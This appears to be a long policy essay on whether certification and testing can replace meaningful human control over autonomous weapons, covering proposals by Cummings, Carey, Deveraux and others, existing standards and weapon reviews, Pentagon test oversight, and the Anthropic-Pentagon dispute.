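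The philosopher Nathan Wood (2026) accepts that circumstances can change after launch but argues that people can still keep control by carefully choosing the conditions of use. Wood imagines an anti-tank weapon that can distinguish a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer. Its users should keep it away from building sites, but they could release it over farmland at night, when farmers are unlikely to be out on heavy machinery and enemy tanks may still be there. Wood borrows a distinction between the "policy loop", in which people set the rules for a weapon, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon carries them out. On this view, controlling the policy loop is enough if users understand the weapon well and can foresee its effects.

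Wood points out that circumstances can change even while a bullet is in the air. But a bullet flies for a second or two, and a drone may search for half an hour. Suppose bulldozers enter the search area at random, on average once every *T* hours. The chance that at least one arrives during a search of *t* hours is:

P = 1 − e<sup>−t/T</sup>

If a bulldozer comes every ten hours on average at night, the chance that one arrives during a half-hour search is about 5%, and during a five-minute search it is less than 1%. If one comes every hour on average by day, the figures are 39% and 8%. The weapon and its test results are the same in all four cases, so a certificate that ignored the time of day and the length of the search would be of little use.

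The Pentagon has acted on similar reasoning. *A Human-Centric Framework* (Deveraux, 2026) describes the Low Cost Autonomous Attack Submunition, a small American weapon that searched for its own ground targets. Engineers developed and tested it successfully, but it never entered service. According to former deputy defence secretary Robert Work, defence leaders thought the risk of unintended attacks was too high, especially if the search covered a larger area or lasted longer.

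### Tracing the decision to a person

Cummings acknowledges that officials can certify the wrong target, as they did with the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, but says that even then "the line of accountability is quite clear". That bombing only weakly supports her claim. The CIA had no written procedure to judge its officers' work against, and the Chinese government did not accept the American explanation, as Time's *How Spooks Botched Belgrade Bombing* reported. A decision made in advance is easier to trace than one made in a cockpit only if someone records who made it, on what evidence and for how long it was valid.

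Certification makes responsibility harder to trace. If certified software mistakes a bulldozer for a tank, the fault may lie with the manufacturer, the testers or a commander who used the weapon outside its approved conditions. Cummings noted in 2019 that the United States indemnified weapon manufacturers against battlefield accidents, and wanted this protection to end, especially for autonomous weapons. While it lasts, a commander can blame the certificate, and the manufacturer has little to lose if the certificate is wrong.

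### Better than which people?

To show that a weapon is better than people, testers need to know how well people perform. The legal scholar Marta Bo has objected that reliable statistics on human targeting errors are lacking. Heller (2025), in *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, replies that psychologists have studied how people decide under stress and that armed forces have extensive data on how accurately soldiers shoot. Heller also argues that a state that wants to use the weapon must prove it would comply with humanitarian law at least as well as soldiers do in the kind of combat where it would be used. Heller thinks states could show this fairly soon for combat in the air and at sea, but perhaps never for close fighting in cities.

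Placing the burden of proof on the state is a good answer to missing data, because a state that can't measure human performance can't claim to have beaten it. The shooting statistics are less helpful because they measure how often soldiers hit what they aim at, not how often they identify the target correctly. The F-15 pilots who shot down two US Black Hawks over Iraq in 1994 hit the helicopters they aimed at, but had mistaken them for Iraqi ones.

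The result also depends on which people the weapon is compared with. A weapon may do better than a tired pilot relying on eyesight, but worse than an analyst with an hour and three sources of intelligence. And to justify removing a supervisor, the weapon alone should have to do better than the weapon and supervisor together. If a weapon misidentifies 4 targets in 100 and people misidentify 8, the weapon passes Cummings's test. But if a supervisor would veto half of the weapon's mistakes, the two together would attack only 2 wrong targets in 100, and removing the supervisor would double that number.

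Bo makes the related point that the real question is how people and machines work together. Heller answers that we want people in the loop if we can't trust the weapon, and out of it if we can. That answer overlooks weapons that are more accurate than people but make mistakes people could catch.

Comparing error rates can also obscure a rise in total errors. If people carry out 1,000 strikes and 4% are wrong, they hit 40 wrong targets. If a more accurate weapon makes 3,000 strikes possible and 2% are wrong, the total is 60. Cummings has a similar worry, that such weapons could make governments less inclined to seek diplomatic solutions, and gives this as a reason to take the strategic layer just as seriously.

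#### Accuracy and proportionality

An average is even less useful for judging proportionality. Suppose a weapon recognises tanks correctly 99 times in 100 and finds one parked beside a clinic. Its record makes it very likely that the object is a tank, but does not help determine whether destroying this tank is worth the probable deaths in the clinic.

Heller argues that humanitarian law mostly relies on things a machine could learn to recognise, such as whether a soldier has raised their hands. The argument is reasonable for distinction, although Heller accepts that some cases need human judgement, such as two boys playing with toy guns. The argument doesn't extend to weighing lives against military advantage.

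Supporters of certification can reply that a weapon doesn't need to make this judgement if its approved conditions keep it away from civilians, or if it breaks off whenever it detects them. Cummings imagines a future weapon that detects a child in the last few seconds and diverts to explode somewhere less harmful. Testers could check whether it does this. But the enemy could then protect tanks by parking them beside clinics, and commanders might want to relax the rule.

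### Target recognition since 2019

Cummings wrote in 2019 that autonomous systems were "deeply flawed in their ability to reliably identify objects". Among other evidence, Cummings cites a 2018 study by M. A. Alcorn and colleagues of how image software handles familiar objects in strange poses. The illustrations show a school bus, a motor scooter and a fire engine, each in a normal position and three unusual ones. Vehicles in unusual positions are rare on roads but common on battlefields. Cummings therefore considered human control essential at the time for attacks on moving targets.

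That judgement was about the software of 2018, and the drones in the Swedish trial and in Ukraine can already do more than it implies. Deveraux writes that target identification is progressing rapidly and, like human judgement, is "not yet perfect".

Much less public evidence exists on how often today's software fails against camouflage, smoke or decoys that its developers didn't anticipate. Schwarz and Renic (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, criticise Heller for relying on manufacturers' figures. One was a 94.78% accuracy rate from a company's material. Another, "nearly 95%", came from a promotional video for a scanner for concealed weapons in places such as shopping malls and hotels. Neither figure is strong evidence that software can recognise a tank under a camouflage net. Cummings's standard therefore holds up better today than the verdict on computer vision, because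 it requires proof in the circumstances of use.

### The moral objection to machine killing

Schwarz and Renic would object to autonomous killing even if the software were perfect. They argue that a machine must not take over the human decision to kill because it has no conception of the value of life or the horror of a violent death. They also deny that setting up a weapon in advance, without knowing exactly whom it will attack, amounts to deciding to kill a particular person. Heller compared such weapons to "reconnaissance by fire", in which soldiers shoot into an area without knowing who is there. Schwarz and Renic answer that those soldiers still understand what it means to kill someone.

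Wood would reply that the machine decides nothing. It carries out a process that people started, and the result is still their doing, just as it is for a soldier who throws a grenade into a building. This reply corrects some loose talk about machines "choosing who dies", but it doesn't answer Schwarz and Renic's objection. They object that a machine has taken over a role that used to depend on human judgement, and they don't claim that it decides as a person would.

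Heller answers by comparing consequences, and considers it ethically problematic to reject autonomous weapons if they would kill six civilians in a battle where soldiers would kill ten. Some opponents would change their minds if the evidence were good enough, and Heller names the philosopher Robert Sparrow as one. Schwarz and Renic doubt that such evidence will appear. They also fear that war becomes crueller when systematic, anonymous processes replace individual human agency.

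Evidence could in principle settle whether autonomous weapons make war crueller, but neither evidence nor a test score can settle whether a person is owed a human decision about their death. The objection that people are owed this decision is strongest when the weapon targets people and has little force when the target is an incoming missile. A certifying body could exclude human targets from a weapon's approved conditions, but a state that accepts the objection in full would have to ban using autonomous weapons against people, however well the weapons perform.

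### Other ways of deciding in advance

Ekelhof's 2019 article *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* also questions whether meaningful human control is the best way to describe the human role. Like the ICRC blog's account of the F-16 mission, which was part of research involving more than 50 practitioners, it looks at where people make decisions in practice. Unlike Cummings, Ekelhof doesn't set a test for the weapon. The blog account also shows a weakness in spreading control over an organisation, because a pilot sent to attack a target that emerges during a flight may not know what the target is or why it matters. Shared control is safe only if the necessary information reaches the right person, and in 1994 it did not get from one controller to another on the same aircraft.

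#### Preset rules and maps

In the Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026), Michael Carey, president of the American Society for AI, argues that human approval of each engagement can't be the main safeguard in a war like Ukraine's. Approval requires a communications link, time to decide and an operator with attention to spare, and all three may be missing on a battlefield full of drones and jamming.

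Carey would have commanders make two kinds of choice before launch. First, they would select a program, which sets the types of target, the rules for attacking them and the level of autonomy. Commanders of warships with the Aegis combat system already do something similar when they choose among preset modes instead of approving every interception. Second, they would divide the map into cells, each with a risk level, a time window and a limit on autonomy. How much a weapon may do in a cell would depend on the weapon's certified rating.

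For example, a drone rated for armoured vehicles might attack them autonomously in an empty field from 22:00 to 22:30. In a neighbouring cell that contains a hospital, it might need a higher rating or direct human control. The drone carries the map and changes its behaviour when it crosses a boundary, and when the window closes it drops to its most restrictive mode. These changes don't need a radio link, but the drone must track its position accurately. If its position estimate can drift by 20 metres per minute without GPS, it could be 400 metres off after 20 minutes, so the field would have to end at least that far from the hospital.

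The proposal would make decisions much easier to trace, because every boundary would have an author, a time and an expiry. An investigator could ask whether the commander classified the field correctly and whether the weapon deserved its rating. But a family could still walk into a field after a commander has classified it as empty. Carey would also welcome maps drafted by AI, provided people make the final designations. But a commander who approves 200 map cells in one morning may check them no more carefully than an officer who approves a target every five seconds. Carey condemns hurried approvals for "laundering the machine's judgment through a human signature", and approving a map in a hurry could do the same.

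#### Ways back into the decision

In the Lieber Institute's *Reentering the Loop*, Eric Talbot Jensen and Carolyn Sharp assume that states will eventually field fully autonomous weapons that they have found capable of complying with the law. They want designers to build in command paths that let people intervene in rare situations that the software can't interpret. Their example is a Soviet officer who declined to report a false warning of nuclear attack, although the computers rated it as highly reliable.

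People often hesitate to overrule a machine that is usually right, so Jensen and Sharp want states to encourage intervention when circumstances call for it. They also want to hold people responsible for unjustified interventions that make things worse. Holding people responsible could discourage good interventions as well as bad ones, though Jensen and Sharp would excuse anyone whose decision was reasonable at the time, whatever the result.

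Jensen and Sharp hold that commanders can't be responsible for an errant weapon they cannot turn off. This conflicts with Cummings's view that responsibility can rest on a decision made before launch. A commander who knowingly launches a weapon that nobody can recall is surely responsible for that choice. Jensen and Sharp are more convincing about defects the commander could not have known about, and an off switch is most useful for those failures.

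#### Certifying the people

Deveraux's framework for the US military has four parts: certification, authority, restrictions and accountability. Certification is for operators and planners, who would earn it through study and simulated missions. Policy would specify which commanders may release which weapons. Divisions or higher headquarters would control those that operate deep in enemy territory, and brigades or battalions would control less controversial ones. Staff would work through a checklist covering flight paths, attack areas and how long the weapon may operate without human contact. After an accident, investigators would share what they learned, possibly through a database like the one the military uses for aviation safety.

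This fills a gap in Cummings's proposal, because an accurate weapon is still dangerous when used by a staff that doesn't understand its limits. But Deveraux also wants policy to state that lawful planning by a certified staff satisfies the requirement for appropriate human judgement. That rule would need some check on the quality of the planning, because staff can complete a checklist as mechanically as an operator clicks "approve".

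| Proposal | What people decide before launch | What needs certification or testing | Human control after launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cummings | Targets and conditions | The target and the weapon | Needed until the weapon proves better than people |
| Ekelhof | Objectives, targets, expected harm and limits | No test proposed | Varies with the mission |
| Carey | Programs and map cells | The weapon, for each program | Needed where the weapon's rating is too low for the cell |
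| Jensen and Sharp | Whether the weapon can comply with the law | The weapon | A way to intervene in rare cases |
| Deveraux | Who may release the weapon, and within what limits | Operators and planners, in addition to tests of the weapon | Not required, but planners may limit time without contact |

### What certification can replace

Cummings calls meaningful human control "illusory" but would keep it wherever no weapon has passed the test. On this reading, certification sets the conditions under which less live human control is acceptable, and those conditions depend on the target as well as the weapon.

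A missile flying for ten minutes towards an isolated bunker needs little supervision if someone has recently confirmed what the bunker is, because an operator watching the flight would seldom learn anything new. A drone searching inhabited farmland for half an hour needs more. Its certificate can state how often it mistakes a bulldozer for a tank, but only a person or system observing the farmland can detect that a bus has just stopped beside the tank. If jamming makes human observation impossible, the commander has to rely on tighter limits or on software that breaks off the attack. If neither is good enough, the weapon should not be launched, however well it did in tests.

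Heller would object that a person with a live link may make matters worse. One way to reduce that risk is to let the supervisor stop an attack but not start one outside the weapon's certified limits. A mistaken veto then usually means a missed target. In missile defence it could mean the loss of a ship and its crew, so the case for removing the veto is strongest there and weakest for a drone with a working link that is searching slowly over land. Carey notes that fibre-optic cables give some drones a link that the enemy can't jam. A good certificate does not justify letting the crews of those drones stop watching.

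## Existing certification standards and weapon reviews

Cummings's proposal needs a body that can examine an autonomous weapon against a written standard and refuse to approve it. Armed forces already have such bodies for aircraft, and most states have a legal duty to review new weapons. Engineers, ministries and legislators have also written documents on safety, machine learning and human oversight, and each covers part of what a certificate would need.

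### How armed forces certify aircraft

Certification of a military aircraft starts with a list of requirements, such as the loads its wings must withstand and how it must behave if an engine fails. The manufacturer and the project team collect evidence from calculations, ground tests and flights. An airworthiness authority outside the project then checks this evidence against each requirement. If the evidence is good enough, the authority approves the aircraft within limits on its speed, weight, altitude and weather. A new engine or new flight software requires another review, and the authority decides which tests the engineers must repeat.

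*Borrowing from Airworthiness*, by Fugger, a Canadian officer, describes Canada's airworthiness system. The commander of the air force is the overall Airworthiness Authority. A technical authority is responsible for design, manufacture and maintenance, and an operational authority for flying, standards and training. A separate investigative authority examines accidents. The defence minister delegates powers to all of them under a federal law. Only authorised people in accredited organisations may work on aircraft, and they must follow approved procedures and meet accepted standards. Commanders can still fly an aircraft that falls short of the usual level of safety if someone with the right authority first assesses and formally accepts the extra risk.

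Fugger proposes a similar structure for autonomous weapons. A general or admiral would run the programme. The technical authority would be a civilian, because few military people become experts in AI and those who do soon move to other posts. Operational authorities in the navy, army, air force and special forces would decide whether each weapon suited their missions and manage its users' training.

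This division of responsibility is the part most worth copying. It might have helped the Patriot crews of 2003, whose training left out the misclassification problem that earlier trials had revealed. Under Fugger's scheme, the official in charge of training would have had to work closely with the official in charge of the software, and someone would have had to sign for any known weakness that remained. Regular audits and independent accident investigations would also work well for autonomous weapons.

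Other parts fit weapons badly. A commander who accepts extra risk with an aircraft mainly endangers the people on board. Fugger would also let a commander with the right authority accept an "extremely high" risk from an autonomous weapon if the military benefit outweighed it. But much of that risk would fall on civilians, and humanitarian law limits how much of it a commander may accept, regardless of who approves it.

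Another difference is that enemies adapt to weapons, so a weapon's test results can become outdated even if nobody has changed the weapon. Ice forms on a wing in much the same way each winter, so tests of de-icing equipment stay valid for years. But an enemy who discovers that a drone ignores tanks under a certain kind of netting will cover more tanks with it.

Fugger also points out that a weapon that learns from its surroundings may be less safe after a mission than before it. The proposed answer is to manage such weapons more closely than aircraft and to reassess the risk of using them. It would be simpler to ban learning during use, so that the weapon on the battlefield is the one the testers examined.

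Finally, an airworthiness certificate covers whether an aircraft can fly safely. The bomber that hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade was presumably airworthy.

Aviation certification also has a mixed record of predicting how operators will behave. When Boeing assessed the safety of the 737 MAX, it assumed that pilots would quickly counter an automatic system that wrongly pushed the nose down. In two crashes in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, the crews faced several alarms at once and did not respond as Boeing had assumed. The US National Transportation Safety Board then called for safety assessments that consider how multiple alarms affect pilots. Certification of an autonomous weapon could easily depend on a similar assumption about how its supervisor will respond.

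### What weapon reviews examine

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, requires each party to review any new weapon, means or method of warfare that it studies, develops, acquires or adopts. The state must determine whether international law would prohibit using it in some or all circumstances. The duty applies to countries that buy weapons as well as those that make them.

More than 170 states are parties to Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which requires them to review new weapons, but estimates usually put the number with a known review procedure at only about 20. Others may review weapons without announcing it, because the treaty does not require states to publish anything. The United States is not a party but reviews its weapons under its own policy.

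Reviewers check whether a treaty bans the weapon outright, as one bans blinding lasers. They also check whether the weapon would cause unnecessary suffering and whether its users can direct it at a military target and limit its effects. They consider the weapon's normal or expected use and may approve it with conditions, such as keeping it out of towns.

Weapon reviewers mostly don't assess operators' performance because they compare weapons with legal rules, and no rule sets how many wrong targets an operator must catch. A reviewer in 2003 could have correctly found Patriot lawful despite its crews' poor training. However, if a weapon is lawful only under supervision, a careful reviewer would have to ask whether a supervisor can do the job. The treaty contains no test for this.

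#### The proposal to assess human control

*Autonomous weapon systems* (2017), by Article 36, a campaign group named after the treaty article, explains that reviews apply the law as it stands, so reviewers have no specific basis for demanding human control unless the law requires it. The group therefore wants a new international duty to keep weapons under meaningful human control, with guidance on how to check this in reviews. It stresses that national reviews would not be enough without the new duty.

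The guidance turns Roff and Moyes's four elements into questions for reviewers, including these:

- Which objects or people, apart from the intended targets, could match the weapon's target profile, and what could make the matching less reliable in different places?
- Can the commander limit the area and duration of the search enough to judge the strikes that may follow?
- What can the weapon report after activation, and is that enough to decide whether it should continue?
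- Can the commander switch it off or change its settings?
- Who, besides the commander, is accountable for how well it works?

The answers affect one another. For example, a weapon with a broad target profile might have to be limited to a smaller area and a shorter search than one with a narrow profile.

A reviewer applying these questions to the farmland drone whose radio link the enemy is jamming would learn that it might mistake a bulldozer for a tank, that it can't report anything and that nobody can switch it off. One reviewer might reject the drone, while another might cut the half-hour search to five minutes and approve it. Both would have followed the guidance, because Article 36 deliberately sets no line between sufficient and insufficient control. That flexibility suits a treaty that has to cover technologies not yet invented, but manufacturers can't design a product to meet a threshold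 they don't know.

The group would also require a new review when engineers change a weapon's sensors or software, or connect existing parts in a new way. For example, an armed drone under human control would need one if it began to take its firing instructions from a separate computer. This requirement is sensible but demanding. If engineers update a drone's software every two weeks and a review takes two months, four new versions will appear before reviewers finish the first. Airworthiness authorities handle this problem by separating major changes from minor ones, but the treaty does not make that distinction.

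### Two safety standards

The US military's general standard for system safety is MIL-STD-882E, which the Defense Department issued in 2012 and amended in 2023. It covers many kinds of equipment, including weapons. Engineers using it list the hazards, rate each by severity and probability, reduce the risks, and ask an official of suitable rank to accept the risks that remain.

Engineers also rate how much control software has over hazardous equipment. Software belongs in the highest category, "autonomous", if no person or safety device could detect and correct its mistakes in time to prevent an accident. If such software could cause a catastrophe, engineers must analyse its requirements, architecture, design and code, and test it in depth. If a person or an independent device has time to step in, the software falls into a lower category, which may require less analysis.

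The standard therefore takes human intervention into account but doesn't require it. It also ranks ways of reducing risk. Engineers should first try to design the hazard out, and should rely on procedures and training only when better measures are impractical. This ranking is awkward for governments that present an operator's approval as their main safeguard, since safety engineers consider human vigilance one of the weakest.

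The standard's definition of a mishap includes unintentional death or damage, so it would seem to cover a drone accidentally hitting a tractor. But the standard gives engineers no way to judge whether an officer properly weighed the civilian deaths expected from a deliberate strike.

#### The draft for machine learning in aircraft

Ordinary aviation software is easier to certify than machine learning because engineers can trace its behavior to written requirements. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, describe machine-learning functions as "inferred from data rather than hard-coded from requirements". An image classifier, for example, learns from data which features indicate a runway or a tank, so no engineer writes them down.

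Since 2019, a joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, two bodies that write aviation standards, has worked on this problem. Its main document, numbered both ARP6983 and ED-324, is still a draft. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) planned to publish it in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* now gives a target of 31 December 2026.

The draft's title is also more modest now. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a "process standard" for development and certification approval, but the title now refers to "development and assurance considerations".

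According to The Air Current, the first version will cover only frozen models, which do not change after training, and only those trained by supervised learning, which uses examples that people have labelled. An image classifier that learned from labelled photographs of tanks would fit this description, but software that learned to search by trial and error in a simulator would not. The committee's study of what that method would require has a target date of June 2027.

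Weapon makers could borrow much of this, especially the rule that the model stays fixed. But the draft is about building dependable aircraft systems, and EUROCAE lists the human-factors work as a separate draft report. Neither covers how closely a person must supervise an attack.

### Five documents on ethics and oversight

IEEE, the engineering association, published IEEE 7007 in 2021. The standard is an ontology (a formal set of concepts and the relations between them) for robots and automated systems designed with ethics in mind. It helps engineers use terms such as "accountability" consistently but does not set a required level of performance.

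Brazil submitted a paper to the UN expert group in 2025 on using IEEE 7007 as a "building block" for confidence-building measures and for the development and use of autonomous weapons (Reaching Critical Will, *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*). Shared definitions would make it easier for states to compare their tests, but would do less to resolve the group's long argument over the word "select", because governments disagreed partly about which weapons the rules should cover.

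The IEEE Standards Association's 2024 framework for human decision-making in defence systems addresses the subject more directly. It identifies the decisions people need to make at each stage of a system's life, including those long before anyone uses it. This fits the evidence that design and training contributed to several bad strikes. But the framework is only guidance, so an inspector couldn't fail a weapon for departing from it.

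NATO's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board began work on a certification standard for responsible AI in February 2023 and hoped to finish it that year. NATO has apparently not published a finished version. The standard was meant to turn the alliance's principles into practical checks. One of these principles calls for "appropriate human-machine interaction" and for ways to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves unexpectedly. Another requires well-defined uses and testing for those uses, which is close to approved conditions of use.

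Britain's Ministry of Defence issued JSP 936, a directive on dependable AI that is binding within the ministry, in November 2024. Projects must establish who is responsible for an AI system and how people will control it throughout its life, and each major part of the ministry must have a senior officer for responsible AI. The project team proposes the form of control and more senior people accept or reject it, so two teams could propose very different arrangements for similar drones.

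Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act sets the most detailed requirements for human oversight. Providers must design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, override it and stop the system safely. For systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses.

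The EU's AI Act does not apply to weapons, because it excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A product with both civilian and military uses can still fall under it. Article 14 of the Act can require two people to check a face match, but nothing in the Act requires anyone to check a bombing target proposed by military software. Article 14 also sets no minimum time for the check, so each person could confirm the match in a few seconds.

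| Document | Status | Scope | Demand on human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIL-STD-882E | In use; amended 2023 | Safety of US military systems | None; the chance to intervene affects how much analysis software needs |
| ARP6983/ED-324 | Draft | Machine learning in aviation | None for weapons; a separate draft covers human factors |
| IEEE 7007 | Published 2021 | Concepts for ethically designed robots | None; it defines terms |
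| IEEE Standards Association framework | Published 2024 as guidance | Defence systems, from planning to use | Identifies decisions for people, without pass marks |
| NATO responsible-AI certification | Planned | AI in the alliance | Based on "appropriate" interaction and the ability to deactivate |
| JSP 936 | Binding in the UK ministry | British military AI | Clear responsibility and defined means of control |
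| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Law since 2024, with duties starting in stages | High-risk civilian AI | Ability to understand, override and stop the system |

### Who would issue the certificate

An airworthiness authority is usually independent of the project but not of the armed forces. In Canada, the officer who heads it also commands the air force. Ministry lawyers normally carry out weapon reviews, and the officials who approve weapons under Directive 3000.09 work for the department that wants to buy them. These insiders understand weapons and can see secret data, which an outside body might struggle to do. But they face pressure from colleagues who need the weapon soon.

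Letting companies certify their own products also carries risk. Before the 737 MAX crashes, the US Federal Aviation Administration had delegated much of the aircraft's certification work to Boeing employees.

#### The Pentagon's test office

The US Director of Operational Test and Evaluation was supposed to be a stronger check. Congress created the office in 1983, after failures that included poor tests of the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun, and made it report to both the defence secretary and Congress. On 27 May 2025, Defence Secretary Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff and eliminate functions that were redundant or not required by law.

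GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the cuts streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity to oversee tests. Staff told the auditors they had to oversee more programmes, or programmes in fields they didn't know well. Staff also lost access to test data for about two months because work on a support contract stopped.

Two Democratic members of Congress gave more of the audit's figures in a letter published by Senator Warren's office (2026). Civilian posts fell from 126 to 30, and weapon programmes under oversight fell from 265 to 173. That is nearly six programmes per civilian post, up from about two, although the office also has military staff. The department expected the changes to save more than $300 million a year.

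The audit's warning that weapons may reach troops with undocumented shortcomings is based largely on what staff said, and GAO did not report that such a weapon had already failed in combat. Still, an office that oversees fewer weapons with less expertise is poorly placed to take on software that needs fresh tests after each major change. Staff also worried that the armed services could use a fast-track purchasing route to avoid some testing. In February 2026, the office was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 fast-track programmes. GAO has asked whether explicit rules are needed to ensure that the office oversees fast-track and classified programmes.

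#### Secrecy

By 31 July 2026, the test office had removed all its unclassified annual reports from its website. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) reports that members of Congress demanded an explanation. Without these reports, the public can't easily tell whether a weapon passed its tests or what problems testers found. The office has good reasons to keep some results secret, since publishing a list of the camouflage that defeats a drone could help an enemy, but these reports were already unclassified.

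According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the defence secretary must report to Congress's defence committees every year until the end of 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The secretary must also tell them within 30 days about any change to Directive 3000.09. These duties let legislators ask questions, but they don't create a body that can withhold approval.

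#### Supplier liability

Besides the indemnities that Cummings wanted to end, US case law protects weapon manufacturers from many lawsuits. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), which concerned the death of a Marine helicopter pilot, the Supreme Court protected military contractors from claims over design defects if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned the government about any dangers that only the supplier knew of.

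People outside the US military may have even less chance of winning a lawsuit. After the USS *Vincennes* shot down the Iranian airliner, relatives of the passengers sued the United States and companies that had helped build the ship's combat system. A federal appeals court rejected the claims in *Koohi v. United States* (1992) because US law bars suits over combat activities in wartime.

Certification could strengthen a manufacturer's protection from liability by helping it prove that the government had approved the specifications and that the weapon met them. Unless legislators also changed the liability rules, a certificate issued under lax standards could protect the manufacturer more than it protected civilians.

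### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Suppliers often know their products' weaknesses best, and the *Boyle* rule gives them a reason to disclose those weaknesses. In a dispute over Anthropic's AI model Claude, the supplier objected to a possible use, and no independent body could judge the objection.

US defence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024 under terms that prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In late 2025, the Defense Department asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". The company dropped most of its other restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current frontier models were not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons. The Congressional Research Service noted in April 2026 that the department was not publicly known to be using any frontier model in such a weapon.

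According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" at a meeting on 24 February 2026, but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. Three days later, after the company refused to give way, Hegseth announced that the department would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers that could expose the government to dangers such as spying or sabotage.

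The company challenged the designations in two courts, which reached opposite results under different laws. On 27 August, the district court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism, though it accepted that the department may choose its own suppliers. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation. The majority found "ample support" for it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

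On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026) discussed the request in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* on 20 November, when it was still pending.

The department has a serious argument about control of its own operations. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), a statement from a conservative policy institute, argues that the military faces uncertainty if an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses of its product. A commander would not want to discover a contractual objection during an operation. The district court found, however, that Anthropic's limits were purely contractual, and that the company couldn't enforce them technically or directly see how the department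 used the model.

Anthropic's restriction resembled a condition of use on a certificate, but the supplier had written it and no authority had checked it. An aircraft manufacturer may propose a maximum speed, but an airworthiness authority examines the evidence and sets the limit that operators must respect. With Claude, the two sides negotiated over the limit as a contract term. The rulings did not settle whether the model could select targets reliably or what evidence would be enough to show it.

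Claude's other official approvals concern the protection of information. Anthropic had received a security clearance after 18 months of vetting, and Claude was authorised to run on government cloud systems with demanding security requirements. Congress has passed no law on how reliable the department's AI models must be. A supplier that saw Anthropic lose its contracts might now be slower to volunteer doubts about its own product.

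### What the documents leave open

None of the documents in the table sets any of the following for a person who approves or supervises attacks:

- the share of the machine's wrong targets that the person must catch, or the share of correct ones they may reject;
- the evidence they must have apart from the machine's own proposal;
- the shortest acceptable time for a decision, or the most decisions they may make in an hour;
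- the number of weapons they may supervise at once;
- the latest moment at which an abort command must still work;
- how old their information about civilians near the target may be.

Existing rules only partly settle when a weapon needs re-approval. Airworthiness authorities have procedures for changes to aircraft, and Directive 3000.09 requires checks after software changes. Neither the procedures nor the directive specifies how much a weapon's targeting software, or the enemy's tactics, may change before earlier test results are no longer valid. None of the documents creates a body outside the purchasing ministry with the power to keep an autonomous weapon out of service.

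The variety of weapons doesn't by itself explain the lack of numerical limits. A single number could not suit both a ship's missile defence and a drone over farmland, but aviation handles similar variety by setting limits for each type of aircraft. Military engineers already write precise rules about operators where they know how to measure the result. For example, the US human-engineering standard, MIL-STD-1472, contains detailed criteria for displays, controls and alarms. An inspector can use it to check that an operator can read the screen, but not that the operator would notice if the system had labelled a tractor as a tank.

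## How a standard could specify and test human control

An inspector could test whether operators notice when software mistakes a tractor for a tank by showing them such mistakes and counting how many they reject. Lapwing, a hypothetical weapon with invented figures, has four drones, each carrying one anti-tank charge, and a ground station with one operator. The drones search farmland using image software. When the software classifies an object as a tank, the drone circles, sends the operator a picture and attacks only if the operator approves.

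Suppose the software proposes 1,000 attacks on tanks, but 50 of the targets (5%) are tractors, bulldozers or lorries. One operator, Ana, catches 90% of these errors, so she stops 45 wrong attacks and lets 5 through, or 0.5% of all proposals. Another, Ben, catches 20%, so he stops 10 and lets 40 through, or 4%. Every attack needs the operator's approval, so both are "in the loop", and a ministry could truthfully make the same promise about either of them. But Ben lets through eight times as many wrong attacks as Ana, and his 4% is only slightly below the 5% that would go through with no operator.

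### From philosophy to requirements

Engineers can't build to a phrase like "meaningful human control", and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's conditions of tracking and tracing are not much easier to build to. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, turned those two conditions into four properties that designers can work on:

- The system has explicit limits on where and how it should operate, and the machine stays within them.
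- The people and the machine have compatible pictures of the task, the surroundings and each other's abilities.
- The people responsible have the ability and the authority to control the system.
- Investigators can trace what the machine did to decisions by people who knew they were responsible.

The limits in the first property extend the car industry's idea of an "operational design domain", the set of roads, weather and traffic a self-driving system is designed for. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues add moral limits, because a machine may be able to do something it shouldn't. For example, a ministry could exclude villages from Lapwing's approved conditions of use even if the system recognised tanks well there.

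The third property includes a rule that nobody should have more responsibility than authority, or more authority than ability. Ben has full authority to reject a target, but if he gets four seconds and a blurred picture, he lacks the ability to do so, and blaming him for a wrong strike would be unfair. The U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026), a bill known as the HALO Act, fits this rule badly. It would make a "designated commander" accountable for each engagement or class of engagements, and it defines that person as the highest-ranking officer with command authority over the weapon. That officer has plenty of authority but may know less about the farmland than anyone else involved.

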